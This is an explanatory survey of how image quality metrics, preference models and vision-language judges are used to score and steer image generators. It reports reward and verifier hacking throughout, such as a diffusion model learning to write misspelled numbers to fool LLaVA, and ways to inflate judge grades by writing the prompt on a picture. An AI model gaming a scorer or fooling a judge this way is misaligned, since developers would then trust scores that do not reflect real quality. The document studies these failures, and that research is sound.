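Responding to invisible changes and missing damage are separate weaknesses in a scorer, and reducing one can make the other worse. A scorer that gave every picture a 5 would be unaffected by invisible changes but would never detect damage. Benchmarks like that of Antsiferova and colleagues measure only the first weakness, so they can rank a metric highly partly because it responds weakly to everything. MANIQA had the smallest average gain in their test, but Hong and colleagues found that it usually failed to score a structurally sound image above a faulty one.

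The two weaknesses also cause different problems during optimisation. Sensitivity to invisible changes lets the optimiser raise the score without improving the picture, while insensitivity to damage lets it spoil the picture in pursuit of another goal without being penalised. Linardos and colleagues ran into the second problem. One of their methods subtracts NIMA's gradient from the classifier's to steer the perturbation away from changes that make the picture less attractive. At a step size of 0.05, the average NIMA score was 4.54, compared with 4.64 for the untouched pictures. Since NIMA hardly reacts to noise, the small drop is weak evidence of how the pictures looked.

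### Who gains from a higher score

Companies and research groups that build video codecs, the programs that compress and decompress video, publish quality metric scores to compare their work. Developers of methods that enlarge or clean up pictures do the same. In 2013, Microsoft described how Bing used estimates of image quality to rank image search results. Shumitskaya and colleagues note that teams in some benchmarks compete over improvements of 0.1%, so even the 1% gain that remained after resizing could determine who wins.

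The best-documented case is VMAF, Netflix's learned metric for estimating how good a compressed video will look to viewers by comparing it with the original. At least two encoders, the open-source libaom and V-Nova's LCEVC, let users tune their output to raise the VMAF score. The FACPA paper says that libaom's developers exploited VMAF's vulnerability. Antsiferova and colleagues, a group that includes all three FACPA authors, say more mildly that the developers meant to improve how the video looks, but that tuning to a learned metric may make it look worse. Whatever the developers intended, an encoder that searches for a higher VMAF score will use any change that raises it, including changes that viewers dislike.

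In a 2021 codec comparison by Moscow State University, the codecs with the best VMAF scores were not the ones viewers liked best. One would expect this if some developers had tuned for VMAF, but it doesn't prove they did, because an imperfect metric will get some rankings wrong even when nobody is trying to fool it.

Nobody knows how common deliberate cheating is. A team that hid an attack inside its codec would have good reason not to disclose it, and organisers would have trouble noticing it unless they also asked viewers to rate the results. Speed used to be an obstacle because an attack that takes seconds per frame would badly hurt a codec's timing results, but FACPA largely removes this obstacle by taking only 15 milliseconds per picture.

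Something similar can happen without a competition. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two pictures look, and developers often train image-restoration networks to minimise it. According to Antsiferova and colleagues, optimising for LPIPS can make pictures brighter, which could be harmful in a medical scan.

### Scores for whole sets of images

The scores described so far apply to one image at a time. Researchers who build generators also want to know whether the output is varied, which requires a score computed over a large set of images. The two best-known scores of this kind use Inception, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories.

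The older one is the Inception Score, which Tim Salimans and colleagues introduced in 2016. For each generated picture x, Inception gives a list of 1,000 probabilities, p(y|x), one for each category y. Averaging these lists over all the pictures gives p(y), the overall mix of categories. The score is

IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is large when Inception gives one label a high probability for each picture and those labels vary widely across the pictures. Clear and varied pictures should therefore score well.

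Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, show why the score can't exceed 1,000. The logarithm of the score equals

ln IS = H(y) − H(y|x)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(y) is the uncertainty about the category of a picture drawn at random from the set, and H(y|x) is the average uncertainty that remains once Inception has processed the picture. Entropy is never negative, so ln IS is at most H(y). With 1,000 categories, H(y) is largest when they are all equally common, and then it equals ln 1,000. A generator reaches the maximum if its pictures cover every category equally and Inception is completely certain about each one. If it covers only ten categories in this way, it scores 10.

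The formula doesn't compare generated images with real photographs. Barratt and Sharma illustrate the problem using single numbers instead of pictures, drawn from two overlapping bell curves centred at −1 and +1. The highest-scoring generator possible produces only infinitely large negative and positive numbers, which score higher than the real data because they leave no doubt about which curve they belong to. A generator that exaggerates the features of each category can outscore real photographs for the same reason.

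Barratt and Sharma took pictures from a generator trained on CIFAR-10 and adjusted each one with up to 100 small gradient sign steps, so that the Inception classifier would assign it to a chosen category. The first picture's target was category 1, the second's was category 2, and so on through all 1,000. The adjusted pictures looked no more natural than before, but their Inception Score was 900.15, at a time when the best published scores were around 10. Starting from random pixels instead gave a score of 986.10.

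Few researchers would deliberately optimise the score this way, and Salimans and colleagues had warned from the start that doing so would produce adversarial examples. Barratt and Sharma were more concerned about indirect optimisation. Many teams used the Inception Score to decide when to stop training, which settings to keep and which network design to publish. Each of these choices selects for a high score, though far more weakly than following the gradient does. The score also depends on which version of Inception computes it. Three versions with similar accuracy gave the same CIFAR-10 photographs scores of 9.7, 10.9 and 11.2, a spread large enough to account for some of the progress papers had reported.

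### Noise that passes for photographs

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, does compare the generated pictures with real ones. For every picture in both sets, Inception computes an embedding, and the FID summarises each set of embeddings by its mean μ and its covariance Σ, which records how the embeddings spread out. With R for the real set and G for the generated one:

FID = ‖μ_R − μ_G‖² + Tr( Σ_R + Σ_G − 2(Σ_R Σ_G)^{1/2} )

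Tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If each embedding were a single number with standard deviation σ, the formula would reduce to (μ_R − μ_G)² + (σ_R − σ_G)². A lower FID is better, and zero means the two sets have the same mean and spread. A generator whose pictures are all good but too similar gets a poor FID because its spread is too small.

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues built sets of meaningless noise with an excellent (low) FID in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022). For each real photograph, they started from random pixels and took 100 gradient steps to bring the noise picture's embedding close to the photograph's. Closely matching each embedding also closely matches the mean and spread of the whole set, which are what FID compares. The FID was 9.94 for noise matched to CIFAR-10 and 1.05 for noise matched to ImageNet. In the same paper,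 StyleGANv2, then one of the best face generators, scored 2.65 against its own training photographs.

The attack also works in reverse. Changing the pixels of ImageNet photographs by at most 0.01 produced a set that looks the same to people but has an FID of about 7,900 relative to the originals. So FID can react strongly to changes nobody sees and can also miss the complete absence of a picture. Inception causes most of this problem. When Alfarra and colleagues replaced it with an adversarially trained version, the same pixel changes had far less effect.

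Alfarra and colleagues' criticism that FID fails to reflect visual quality is less convincing. StyleGANv2 has a setting that makes its faces more typical, which removes flaws but also reduces variety. With this setting at 0.7, the faces looked better than at 1.0, but the FID rose from 2.65 to 21.81. FID is meant to penalize missing variety, so it should get worse here, and a single number can't show whether quality or variety has changed.

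### Training a generator on FID

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried FID as a reward in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, even though results like these make it look like a poor choice. They thought that rewarding pictures one at a time was itself a cause of reward hacking. When each picture is rewarded separately, they can all drift towards the same high-scoring look, which lowers a reward computed on the whole set.

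The practical difficulty is that FID usually needs about 50,000 pictures and gives a single number for all of them, which tells the generator almost nothing about which pictures helped. Li and colleagues therefore keep a reference set of 5,000 generated pictures. In each round of training:

1. The generator makes groups of 50 new pictures.
2. The program swaps each group in turn into the reference set, in place of 50 pictures from the same categories.
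3. It computes the FID between the changed set and 5,000 real photographs. The reward for all 50 pictures is the negative of this number.
4. It compares each group's reward with the average for the round and trains the generator on the best quarter of the pictures.

Every ten rounds the program replaces the whole reference set with pictures from the current generator. Computing the FID took only 8% of the training time.

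They applied this to SiT, a generator that makes pictures of a requested ImageNet category. After 450 training steps, its FID, measured on 50,000 pictures, had improved from 8.30 to 5.77. They also trained the same generator on ImageReward until that reward stopped rising, and its FID worsened to 34.26. Comparing FID alone would be unfair, since only one of the two generators was trained on it, but the published examples also clearly show that the ImageReward generator's pictures within each category became nearly alike and that many had strange rainbow patterns.

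To check whether the generator had learned to fool Inception, as the noise pictures did, Li and colleagues used a held-out measure that replaces Inception's embeddings with those of DINOv2, a network trained in a different way. The distance fell from 230.39 to 164.88, almost the same proportional improvement as in FID. Because perturbations often transfer poorly between networks of different designs, this is good evidence that the pictures had moved closer to photographs. Variety may have decreased slightly. Recall, which estimates how much of the range of real photographs the generator covers, fell from 0.753 to 0.726, though a related measure called coverage rose.

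FID probably remained reliable here partly because the optimisation was much weaker than in the attack by Alfarra and colleagues. They adjusted every pixel using Inception's gradient, whereas the generator got one number for 50 pictures and could change its output only by changing its weights. Li and colleagues constrained the optimiser further in a second experiment, where it could adjust only how eight saved copies of another generator, EDM2, were averaged. The FID of the smallest version improved from 3.74 to 3.52.

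Second, FID has a target that the generator can overshoot. A preference model may keep giving higher scores as colours get stronger, but FID gets worse once the generated pictures are more colourful than the real ones, because adding colour then moves the two sets further apart. This protection is limited, because a set of pictures can match the real photographs' embeddings without resembling the photographs, as the noise pictures did.

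The experiment shows that a few hundred steps of training on FID can bring a generator closer to real photographs without obvious reward hacking. Li and colleagues report no human ratings, so it doesn't show that people prefer the results. They also tested only ImageNet categories, and the method would need a suitable set of real photographs to work with free-form prompts. Even a perfect FID would mean only that the pictures resemble the reference photographs, and many of ImageNet's are ordinary snapshots.

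## Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language judge can check details that other scorers don't measure separately. A preference model gives one number for the whole picture, but a developer can ask a judge whether there are three pianos and whether they are black. The judge is a general-purpose model that can already answer questions about images, so the developer doesn't have to collect human ratings first. But the developer has to turn the answers into numbers to use them as a reward.

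### From an answer to a number

Suppose a prompt asks for three black pianos in a theatre, seen from the side, and the picture matches the prompt except that it shows only two pianos.

The simplest method is to ask the judge for a grade. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a single score from 0.0 to 5.0 for quality, coherence and relevance. Such a grade can reflect anything visible in the picture, including flaws nobody thought to ask about, such as a warped keyboard. But the developer can't tell whether a 3.5 is due to a missing piano or dull lighting.

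Grades also tend to bunch together. *VisJudge-Bench* (2025) had models grade charts and other data visualisations, and the grades from several, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, peaked sharply around 4.0. If eight candidate pictures all get a 4, the grades don't help a developer choose between them. Averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, breaks most of these ties. ArtiMuse uses this method.

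Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, compare direct grades with other methods. One of these, VQAScore, asks whether the picture shows what the prompt describes and uses the probability that the judge answers "yes". The judge may also give some probability to irrelevant words, so a developer can divide by the combined probability of the two answers that matter:

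score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = sigmoid(z_yes − z_no)

Here z is the number the model computes for each possible next word before converting these numbers into probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, the score is 0.75. Exact ties are rare, but the score mixes how well the picture matches the prompt with how certain the judge is. A score of 0.75 might mean only that the judge can't count pianos reliably. The question also isn't about quality, so an ugly picture of three black pianos may score as high as a beautiful one.

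A checklist splits the prompt into smaller questions: is this a theatre, are there pianos, are there exactly three, are they black, and is the view from the side? The example picture passes four of the five, so it scores 0.8, and the developer can see which one it failed. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives an example of a picture from a generator trained on HPSv3. The picture had a high HPSv3 score, but checking it against explicit rules showed that it got details of the prompt wrong.

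Checklists miss any error their questions don't cover. Five yes-or-no questions also allow only six scores, and unless the developer weights the questions, a missing piano lowers the score as much as a wrong camera angle.

Wang, Pang and colleagues found that blurring pictures lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's direct grades by 7 to 12 points out of 100 and its probability of "yes" by 8, but its checklist scores by only 1 to 4. The checklist questions are about a picture's content rather than its sharpness. The effect also depended on the judge, since blurring lowered none of the older LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores by more than 2 points.

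The developer can also show the judge two or more pictures and ask which is best. This can separate pictures that would both get a 4, but it doesn't show whether either is good. To turn these choices into scores, the developer can either count how often each picture wins or fit a Bradley-Terry model.

### The picture shown first

A judge's choice can depend on the order of the pictures. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) used 300 prompts about scenes from ten countries. Each prompt came with three or four pictures that people had already rated from 0 to 1 for how well they matched it. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, chose the best picture for each prompt three times, with the pictures in a different order each time.

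The judge chose the first picture in 49% of cases, compared with 28% expected by chance. Changing the order of the pictures changed its choice for 60% of the prompts. For a prompt about a family lunch in Chile, it always chose whichever picture came first, so the human rating of its choice was 0, 0.50 or 0.83 depending on the order.

With one order per prompt, the judge chose pictures with an average rating of 0.770. Random choice would have averaged 0.730 and the best available pictures 0.929, so the judge gained about a fifth of the possible improvement. Choosing by CLIP similarity, which doesn't depend on order, did better. An 8-billion-parameter judge did better still and showed almost no preference for any position.

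Order also affects judgements of video. *AesRM* reports that UniRM, a model that compares two videos, reversed its preference on 30% of the pairs in one test set and 10% in another when the order changed. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), human-edited videos beat AI-edited ones 55.6% of the time when the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, saw them first, but only 20.2% when it saw them second. Repeating the comparisons in the same order wouldn't reveal this bias, because the judge's answers agreed in 83% to 87% of cases across repeated runs.

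Some tests for order dependence can miss it. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) compares a judge's accuracy before and after swapping the two images in every pair. If the better image comes first in half of the pairs, a judge that always chooses the first image is right 50% of the time in both orders, so the comparison shows no difference. *AesRM* avoids this by counting how often the judge chooses a different image after the swap.

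The usual remedy is to show the judge the options in several orders and combine its answers. In Seo's test, taking the majority choice over three orders raised the small judge's advantage over random choice from 0.039 to 0.065. On the 40% of prompts where the judge made the same choice in all three orders, the advantage was 0.141.

Agreement with a second judge was misleading. Seo compared Qwen's choices with those of SmolVLM2, a weaker model that also favoured early positions. On the 59 prompts where the two agreed, Qwen's choices were worse than random picks. The models' shared preference for early positions could make them agree on a bad picture.

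### Eight turtles labelled as six

A generator controls what is in the picture, including any writing, but not the order in which pictures are shown, so it normally can't exploit a preference for the first one.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) trained the generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 with rewards from LLaVA, an early open vision-language model. In the main experiment, LLaVA described what was happening in each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the meaning of the prompt. This worked well, and the generator learned to draw a dolphin riding a bike, which it had never managed before.

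Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that most such scenes in the generator's original training data may have been cartoons, or that LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily.

The team also trained the generator on prompts of the form "n animals", where n is a number. The generator learned to write something that looked like the number instead of drawing that many animals. One picture has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, evidently in response to a request for six, and LLaVA accepted the misspelled text as the number. The paper gives examples but doesn't report how often this happened or which question LLaVA answered for these prompts.

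Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack, a term from a 2021 article about CLIP by Gabriel Goh and colleagues. CLIP can identify an object by the words on it rather than by what it is, so it may classify an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. This probably comes from CLIP's training on captioned images. The words on a sign, a book cover or a package often reappear in the caption, so reading them helps match the image to its caption. Pictures whose words contradict their contents are rare, so training did little to teach CLIP which to rely on. LLaVA processes images through a CLIP network and can have the same weakness.

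The attack on LLaVA emerged during training without anyone designing it. Web images often contain writing, so a generator trained on them will sometimes produce marks that look like letters. If the marks in one picture resemble "six", LLaVA is more likely to report six animals, and the picture gets a higher reward. Reinforcement learning (see the section on training) then makes similar pictures more likely, so the next batch contains more and clearer writing. The generator needs no information about how LLaVA reads text, because the reward alone favours pictures that fool LLaVA.

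The judge has to read any writing in the picture, because some prompts require it, for example on a shop sign, but it must do so without treating the words as evidence of what else is in the picture.

Unwanted text is still a problem in newer systems. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage garbled text the prompt didn't request, and adds a separate check to penalise it. The cause may differ from that in the turtle case, since a reward model could favour text because good posters and advertisements contain it.

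### How much visible changes raise the score

Hwang and colleagues tested whether judges give pictures higher grades after changes that don't make the pictures match the prompt better. They wrote the whole prompt, a keyword or the words "Reference Image" on the picture, drew boxes around the main objects, changed the brightness or the mid-tones, added a black border, or applied a beauty filter to faces.

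The test used 500 pictures from DALL-E 3, 100 each of people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. The team generated many of them from altered prompts so that they would not match the original prompts, which left plenty of room for grades to rise. The table gives average grades on a scale of 0 to 5 and the gains from three of the changes. The figures for boxes exclude the outdoor scenes, which had no objects to mark.

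| Judge | Original grade | Whole prompt written on picture | Boxes around objects | Brightness changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | +0.10 | +0.17 | +0.05 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.63 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | +0.25 | +0.52 | +0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.40 | +0.27 | +0.47 | +0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | +0.21 | −0.03 | +0.07 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.34 | +0.82 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
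| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 3.13 | +0.64 | +0.13 | +0.12 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.86 | +0.82 | −0.11 | +0.20 |

Writing the prompt on the picture raised the average grade for every judge and every kind of picture, by between 3% and 110%. The largest percentage increases came from low starting grades. For example, LLaVA-1.5-13B's average grade for pictures of animals rose 110%, from 0.83 to 1.74. Boxes had a large effect on some judges and almost none on others. More capable models weren't always more resistant, as boxes affected GPT-4.1 more than GPT-4.1-mini.

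The small gains are less convincing. Hwang and colleagues tried 16 brightness settings and reported the one that raised the grade most for each judge and kind of picture. With that many attempts, some gain would probably appear by chance, and for some judges the most effective setting made the picture darker. The beauty filter, which had only one setting, raised the average grade from four judges and lowered it from the other four. For the written prompt, the team chose among only five positions, and that choice is unlikely to explain gains of 0.8 points.

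Wang, Pang and colleagues found much smaller effects from fixed changes. They added faint prompt text, borders or boxes to pictures and scored the results in six ways with each of two judges. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the average score moved by less than 1 point out of 100. The largest gain was 7.9 points, which came from adding the text when the score was LLaVA-1.5-7B's probability of "yes". The same text raised that judge's direct grades and checklist scores by about a point at most, so the scoring method can matter as much as the judge.

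Combining two changes added little in most cases. Hwang and colleagues tried every pair on GPT-4.1-mini and reported the most effective one for each kind of picture. For indoor scenes, the gain rose from 17.1% with the best single change to 22.9% with the best pair, but for animals it rose only from 14.0% to 14.2%. They say that a pair gains less than the sum of its parts, but their figures show an exception for pictures of people, where the written prompt gained 4.5%, the beauty filter gained 2.9%, and the two together gained 10.3%.

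Telling GPT-4.1-mini to ignore superficial changes barely helped. The grade increase from the written prompt fell from 5.8% to 5.3%, and the increase from a black border fell from 10.4% to 10.1%. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the increase from the border to 7.4%, but boxes, which had lowered the grade by 1.0%, now raised it by 4.1%.

The changes also affected which of two pictures the judge chose. Hwang and colleagues generated a second picture for each prompt and had the judge compare it with the original in both orders. In four of the five groups, the originals won no more often than the new pictures. In all four, the originals won more often after the team wrote the prompt on them. A developer who compared two generators this way could pick the wrong one if only one tended to put writing in its pictures.

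### Newer judges

A search in October 2026 found no study that repeated Hwang and colleagues' test on current judges. The closest is *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026), which tested 26 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models graded written answers to questions about images on a scale from 1 to 10, but did not grade generated images.

One test added words from the question to the image, which should not affect the grade. If y is the original grade and ŷ the new one, stability is the average of

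1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

The denominator is the largest change possible from the original grade, so a score of 1 means no grade changed. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.93, GPT-5.1 scored 0.91 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Gemini's score corresponds to an average change of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points. The newer judges are steadier, but the measure counts both rises and falls in grades and includes ordinary variation between runs, so it doesn't show how much a generator could gain by adding text.

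Some judges hardly seem to use the image. Lee and colleagues had judges grade written answers with the image replaced by a black rectangle. A reliable judge should then give a much lower grade, because it can no longer check the answer. Gemini 3 Pro's grades fell by 91% of the largest possible amount, Claude Opus 4.5's by 68% and GPT-5.1's by only 19%. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that seeing the image improved judges' performance by less than 5% when they graded answers to questions about images. These results may overstate the problem for image generation, where the judge has no written answer to grade and must get its evidence from the picture.

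More detailed instructions worked better in a study by Lee and colleagues than Hwang and colleagues' general warning had. Judges had to break the task into criteria, inspect the question, the image and the answer separately, and then give a grade. The average reliability score across the nine tests, where 1 is the best possible, rose from 0.66 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini. The score hardly changed for LLaVA-Critic-7B, which was trained specifically to judge.

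## Selecting and steering images with a score

A developer can use any of these scorers without changing the generator's weights. The simplest way is to generate several pictures and keep the one with the highest score. Stronger methods use the score to search for better starting noise, or to steer a picture in a chosen direction while the generator is still making it.

These methods differ in how much information they get from the scorer. Choosing one image out of 64 provides at most as much information as six yes-or-no answers. A gradient provides a separate number for every value in the noise, often thousands at each step, so an optimiser that follows it can find weaknesses in the scorer that selection would almost never find.

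### Best-of-n

In best-of-n selection, the generator makes n pictures for the same prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. To see how far this moves the output from the base model, let u be a picture's place in the ranking of everything the generator could draw for the prompt, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Selection multiplies the probability of a picture at u by

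n·u^(n−1)

With n = 4, the top picture becomes four times as likely as before, and a picture in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely. The KL divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected pictures. For those pictures the average of ln u is −1/n, so

KL = ln n + (n − 1)·(−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64. If some pictures have tied scores, the true divergence is smaller, so in general the formula is an upper bound.

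Best-of-n selection makes any image at most n times as likely as it is under the base model, so it can only return images the base model already produces. If the base model draws exactly six turtles in one picture out of 10,000, best-of-64 would produce six turtles at most 64 times in 10,000, even with a perfect scorer.

The same limit protects against adversarial examples. For the weighted-sum scorer described earlier, an invisible change aligned with the weights raised the score by 0.59, while a typical random change moved it by about 0.0015. Keeping the best of 64 random changes would raise the score by only about 0.004, because none of them would be closely aligned with the weights.

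Generating more pictures to choose from also brings quickly diminishing returns. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) generated 500 pictures for each of the 200 prompts in DrawBench, a varied set of test prompts. The best score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of pictures for ImageReward, CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor. Going from 50 pictures to 500 therefore adds only about as much as going from 5 to 50.

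A small KL divergence from the base model doesn't guarantee a good choice. Any base model produces some glossy pictures that leave out part of the prompt, and a scorer that overvalues gloss will pick those.

### Searching for better starting noise

With a fixed sampling method, the same prompt and starting noise always give the same picture, so a developer can look for a better picture by looking for better noise. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to do this. Random search is best-of-n. Zero-order search starts from one draw of noise, tries a few others at a fixed distance from it, and repeats from the best one. Search over paths works on unfinished pictures. It adds several different draws of fresh noise to each, removes some of the noise, and keeps the results with the highest scores. It scores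 an unfinished picture using the generator's current estimate of the finished one.

Ma and colleagues call the scorers "verifiers" and measure compute by how many times the generator's network runs. FLUX.1-dev needs 30 runs per picture, so their limits of 1,920 to 3,840 runs allow 64 to 128 pictures per prompt. The table shows results for random search on DrawBench with 2,880 runs, or 96 pictures, per prompt. For the last column, Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the chosen pictures from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including visual quality and accuracy to the prompt.

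| Scorer used to choose | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one picture) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Choosing images by the aesthetic predictor lowered their CLIPScore, and vice versa. Ma and colleagues call this *verifier hacking*, in which the search selects for whatever its own scorer overvalues, at the expense of qualities that another scorer measures. They suggest that the aesthetic predictor gives higher scores to highly stylised pictures that stray from the prompt.

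The losses were only 2% to 3%, and the Gemini grade rose in every case. Under the stricter definition of reward hacking, which requires people to judge the pictures to be worse, these results would count only if people disagreed with Gemini. Ma and colleagues point out that search leaves the generator unchanged, so it could have produced any of the chosen pictures by chance.

The damage is clearer when the task depends on details. On T2I-CompBench, which tests whether pictures match specific parts of their prompts, choosing by the aesthetic predictor lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58, while choosing by ImageReward raised it to 0.74. When Ma and colleagues chose ImageNet pictures using classifiers built on CLIP or DINO (another image network), the Inception Score improved, but the pictures also became more alike as the budget grew.

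The two local searches preserved more variety on ImageNet, but they had little advantage on DrawBench. Random search got the highest Gemini grade with every scorer, and searching with the aesthetic predictor lowered CLIPScore by about the same amount under all three methods.

Selection can also take less computing power than using a larger generator. The smaller PixArt-Σ with selection used about a tenth of the computing power FLUX.1-dev used for one picture, and got a Gemini grade of 85.62, compared with 84.29 for FLUX.1-dev.

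### Choosing a picture piece by piece

Riise and colleagues applied search to Infinity, an autoregressive generator that builds a picture from discrete codes instead of removing noise. Infinity works in 13 stages, from coarse to fine, and runs its network once per stage. A search can therefore keep a good coarse layout and try several ways of completing it without recomputing the earlier stages.

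The best method tested was beam search. In its largest version, the program keeps three partial pictures, tries ten continuations of each, finishes and scores all 30, and carries the best three to the next stage. Over 13 stages it scores 390 pictures using 2,730 network runs, compared with 5,070 for generating 390 pictures independently.

With the aesthetic predictor as the scorer, the average score rose from 6.06 for a single picture to 7.19 with random search and 7.75 with beam search. CLIPScore fell from 0.71 to 0.67 with both methods. Riise and colleagues regard this as verifier hacking too, though the extra gain from beam search didn't lower CLIPScore any further. They report no human ratings, so it's hard to know whether people would like the pictures that averaged 7.75.

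Repeated selection can move the output much further from the base model than a single choice can. In a simpler version of the method, the program keeps one partial picture and chooses among 30 continuations at each of the 13 stages. Each choice can make a particular continuation up to 30 times as likely, so a finished picture could in principle become up to 30¹³ times as likely. Choosing once among 390 pictures, the same total number of candidates, can make a picture at most 390 times as likely. Real searches won't come near the larger figure, but a developer can no longer use the number of pictures scored to judge how far the output has moved.

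Riise and colleagues credit the stage-by-stage design for getting larger gains with Infinity than Ma and colleagues got with FLUX. Part of the difference probably comes from the generators. Plain best-of-54 raised Infinity's aesthetic score by 0.86, while best-of-96 raised FLUX's by only 0.59, which suggests that Infinity's pictures vary more.

The choice of scorer also mattered. In tests with 195 pictures per prompt, LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language judge, chose pictures that scored 0.36 for spatial relationships, while ImageReward's choices scored 0.27. ImageReward did slightly better on colour, shape and texture. But the benchmark checks those with a version of BLIP, the network ImageReward is built on, so some of its advantage may come from shared biases.

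### Following the gradient back to the noise

Most learned scorers are differentiable, and so is the generator. A program can therefore calculate how each number in the starting noise affects the score, then adjust all the numbers at once to raise the score. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) does this with generators that make a picture in a single step. It takes 20 to 50 seconds per picture, compared with 10 to 40 minutes for earlier methods, which had to carry the gradient back through dozens of denoising steps.

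Let ε be the noise, p the prompt, G the generator and Rᵢ the scorers. ReNO repeats this update 50 times and keeps the highest-scoring picture it finds along the way:

ε ← ε + η·∇[ 0.01·K(ε) + Σ λᵢ·Rᵢ(G(ε, p), p) ]

Here η is the step size. The four scorers are ImageReward, HPSv2, PickScore and CLIPScore. The weights λᵢ compensate for their different scales and give ImageReward the most influence. The program also limits the length of each gradient to prevent sudden jumps.

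The term K penalises unlikely noise. A draw of d random numbers from a standard bell curve nearly always has a length ‖ε‖ close to √d, and K is the logarithm of how likely a given length is, up to a constant:

K(ε) = (d − 1)·ln‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

The penalty on the noise ε is smallest when ‖ε‖² = d − 1, where d is the number of values in ε. For 16,384 values, that is a length of about 128. The penalty is weak protection because it depends only on length. Noise in which every value equals 1 has a length of exactly 128, so it incurs almost no penalty, although a random draw would never look like that.

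Eyring and colleagues tested each scorer separately on SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion. Optimising CLIPScore alone raised the T2I-CompBench colour score from 0.55 to 0.66 but lowered the aesthetic score from 5.65 to 5.48. Using all four scorers raised the colour score to 0.78 and the aesthetic score to 5.70. When they also tried the aesthetic predictor as an objective, the aesthetic score rose but the pictures didn't always look better, perhaps because the predictor doesn't use the prompt.

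The ReNO paper also tests whether each scorer's ratings improve when that scorer is left out of the optimisation. With SD-Turbo, the omitted scorer gave a higher score to between 80% and 95% of the pictures. HPSv2, PickScore and CLIPScore all use the same kind of CLIP network, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. ImageReward doesn't use that kind of network, and its score still rose for 90% of the pictures when ReNO optimised only the other three.

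Human ratings support the result. People recruited online preferred pictures SD-Turbo made with ReNO to those it made without it 77% of the time. ReNO also raised SD-Turbo's score from 0.49 to 0.62 on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether pictures contain what their prompts request. So a few dozen gradient steps on a mix of scorers can produce real improvements, at least with a generator whose pictures are fairly poor to begin with.

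### When noise optimisation goes wrong

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, studied Direct Noise Optimisation (DNO), which adjusts the noise at every denoising step to raise the score from a single scorer, and has its own penalty on unlikely noise. When they asked Stable Diffusion v1.5 for a fly and used DNO to raise the aesthetic score, the score went up but the picture no longer showed a fly. When the reward was how dark the picture was, DNO produced almost completely black pictures, in one case losing the white cat from the prompt.

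Zhai and colleagues argue that penalties on the noise can't stop noise optimisation from fooling the scorer, because a tiny change in noise can produce a very different picture. It can, but the new picture needn't be a bad one, since every ordinary draw of noise also gives a different picture. A more likely problem is that gradient steps can find noise that random sampling would almost never produce. Best-of-n can make a picture at most n times as likely as it is in a single random draw, but noise optimisation has no such limit.

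Their method, MIRA, penalises changes in how the generator behaves while it makes the picture. Let z₀ be the original noise and z the optimised noise, and let s be the direction in which the generator moves the unfinished picture x_t at step t. The penalty is

β·Σ_t σ_t²·( ‖s(x_t | z₀)‖² − ‖s(x_t | z)‖² )

where σ_t² sets how much each step counts and β sets the strength of the whole penalty. It stands in for the KL divergence between the two distributions of pictures, which is too hard to compute directly.

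This quantity stayed near zero for MIRA and grew steadily for DNO. MIRA was designed to keep it low, so its result isn't surprising. The quantity also compares only the sizes of the two sets of directions, so quite different pictures could give the same total. CMMD, a separate measure that compares whole sets of pictures, is more convincing. On CMMD, DNO's output was 0.281 away from a set of 900 base-model pictures, while MIRA's was 0.063 away.

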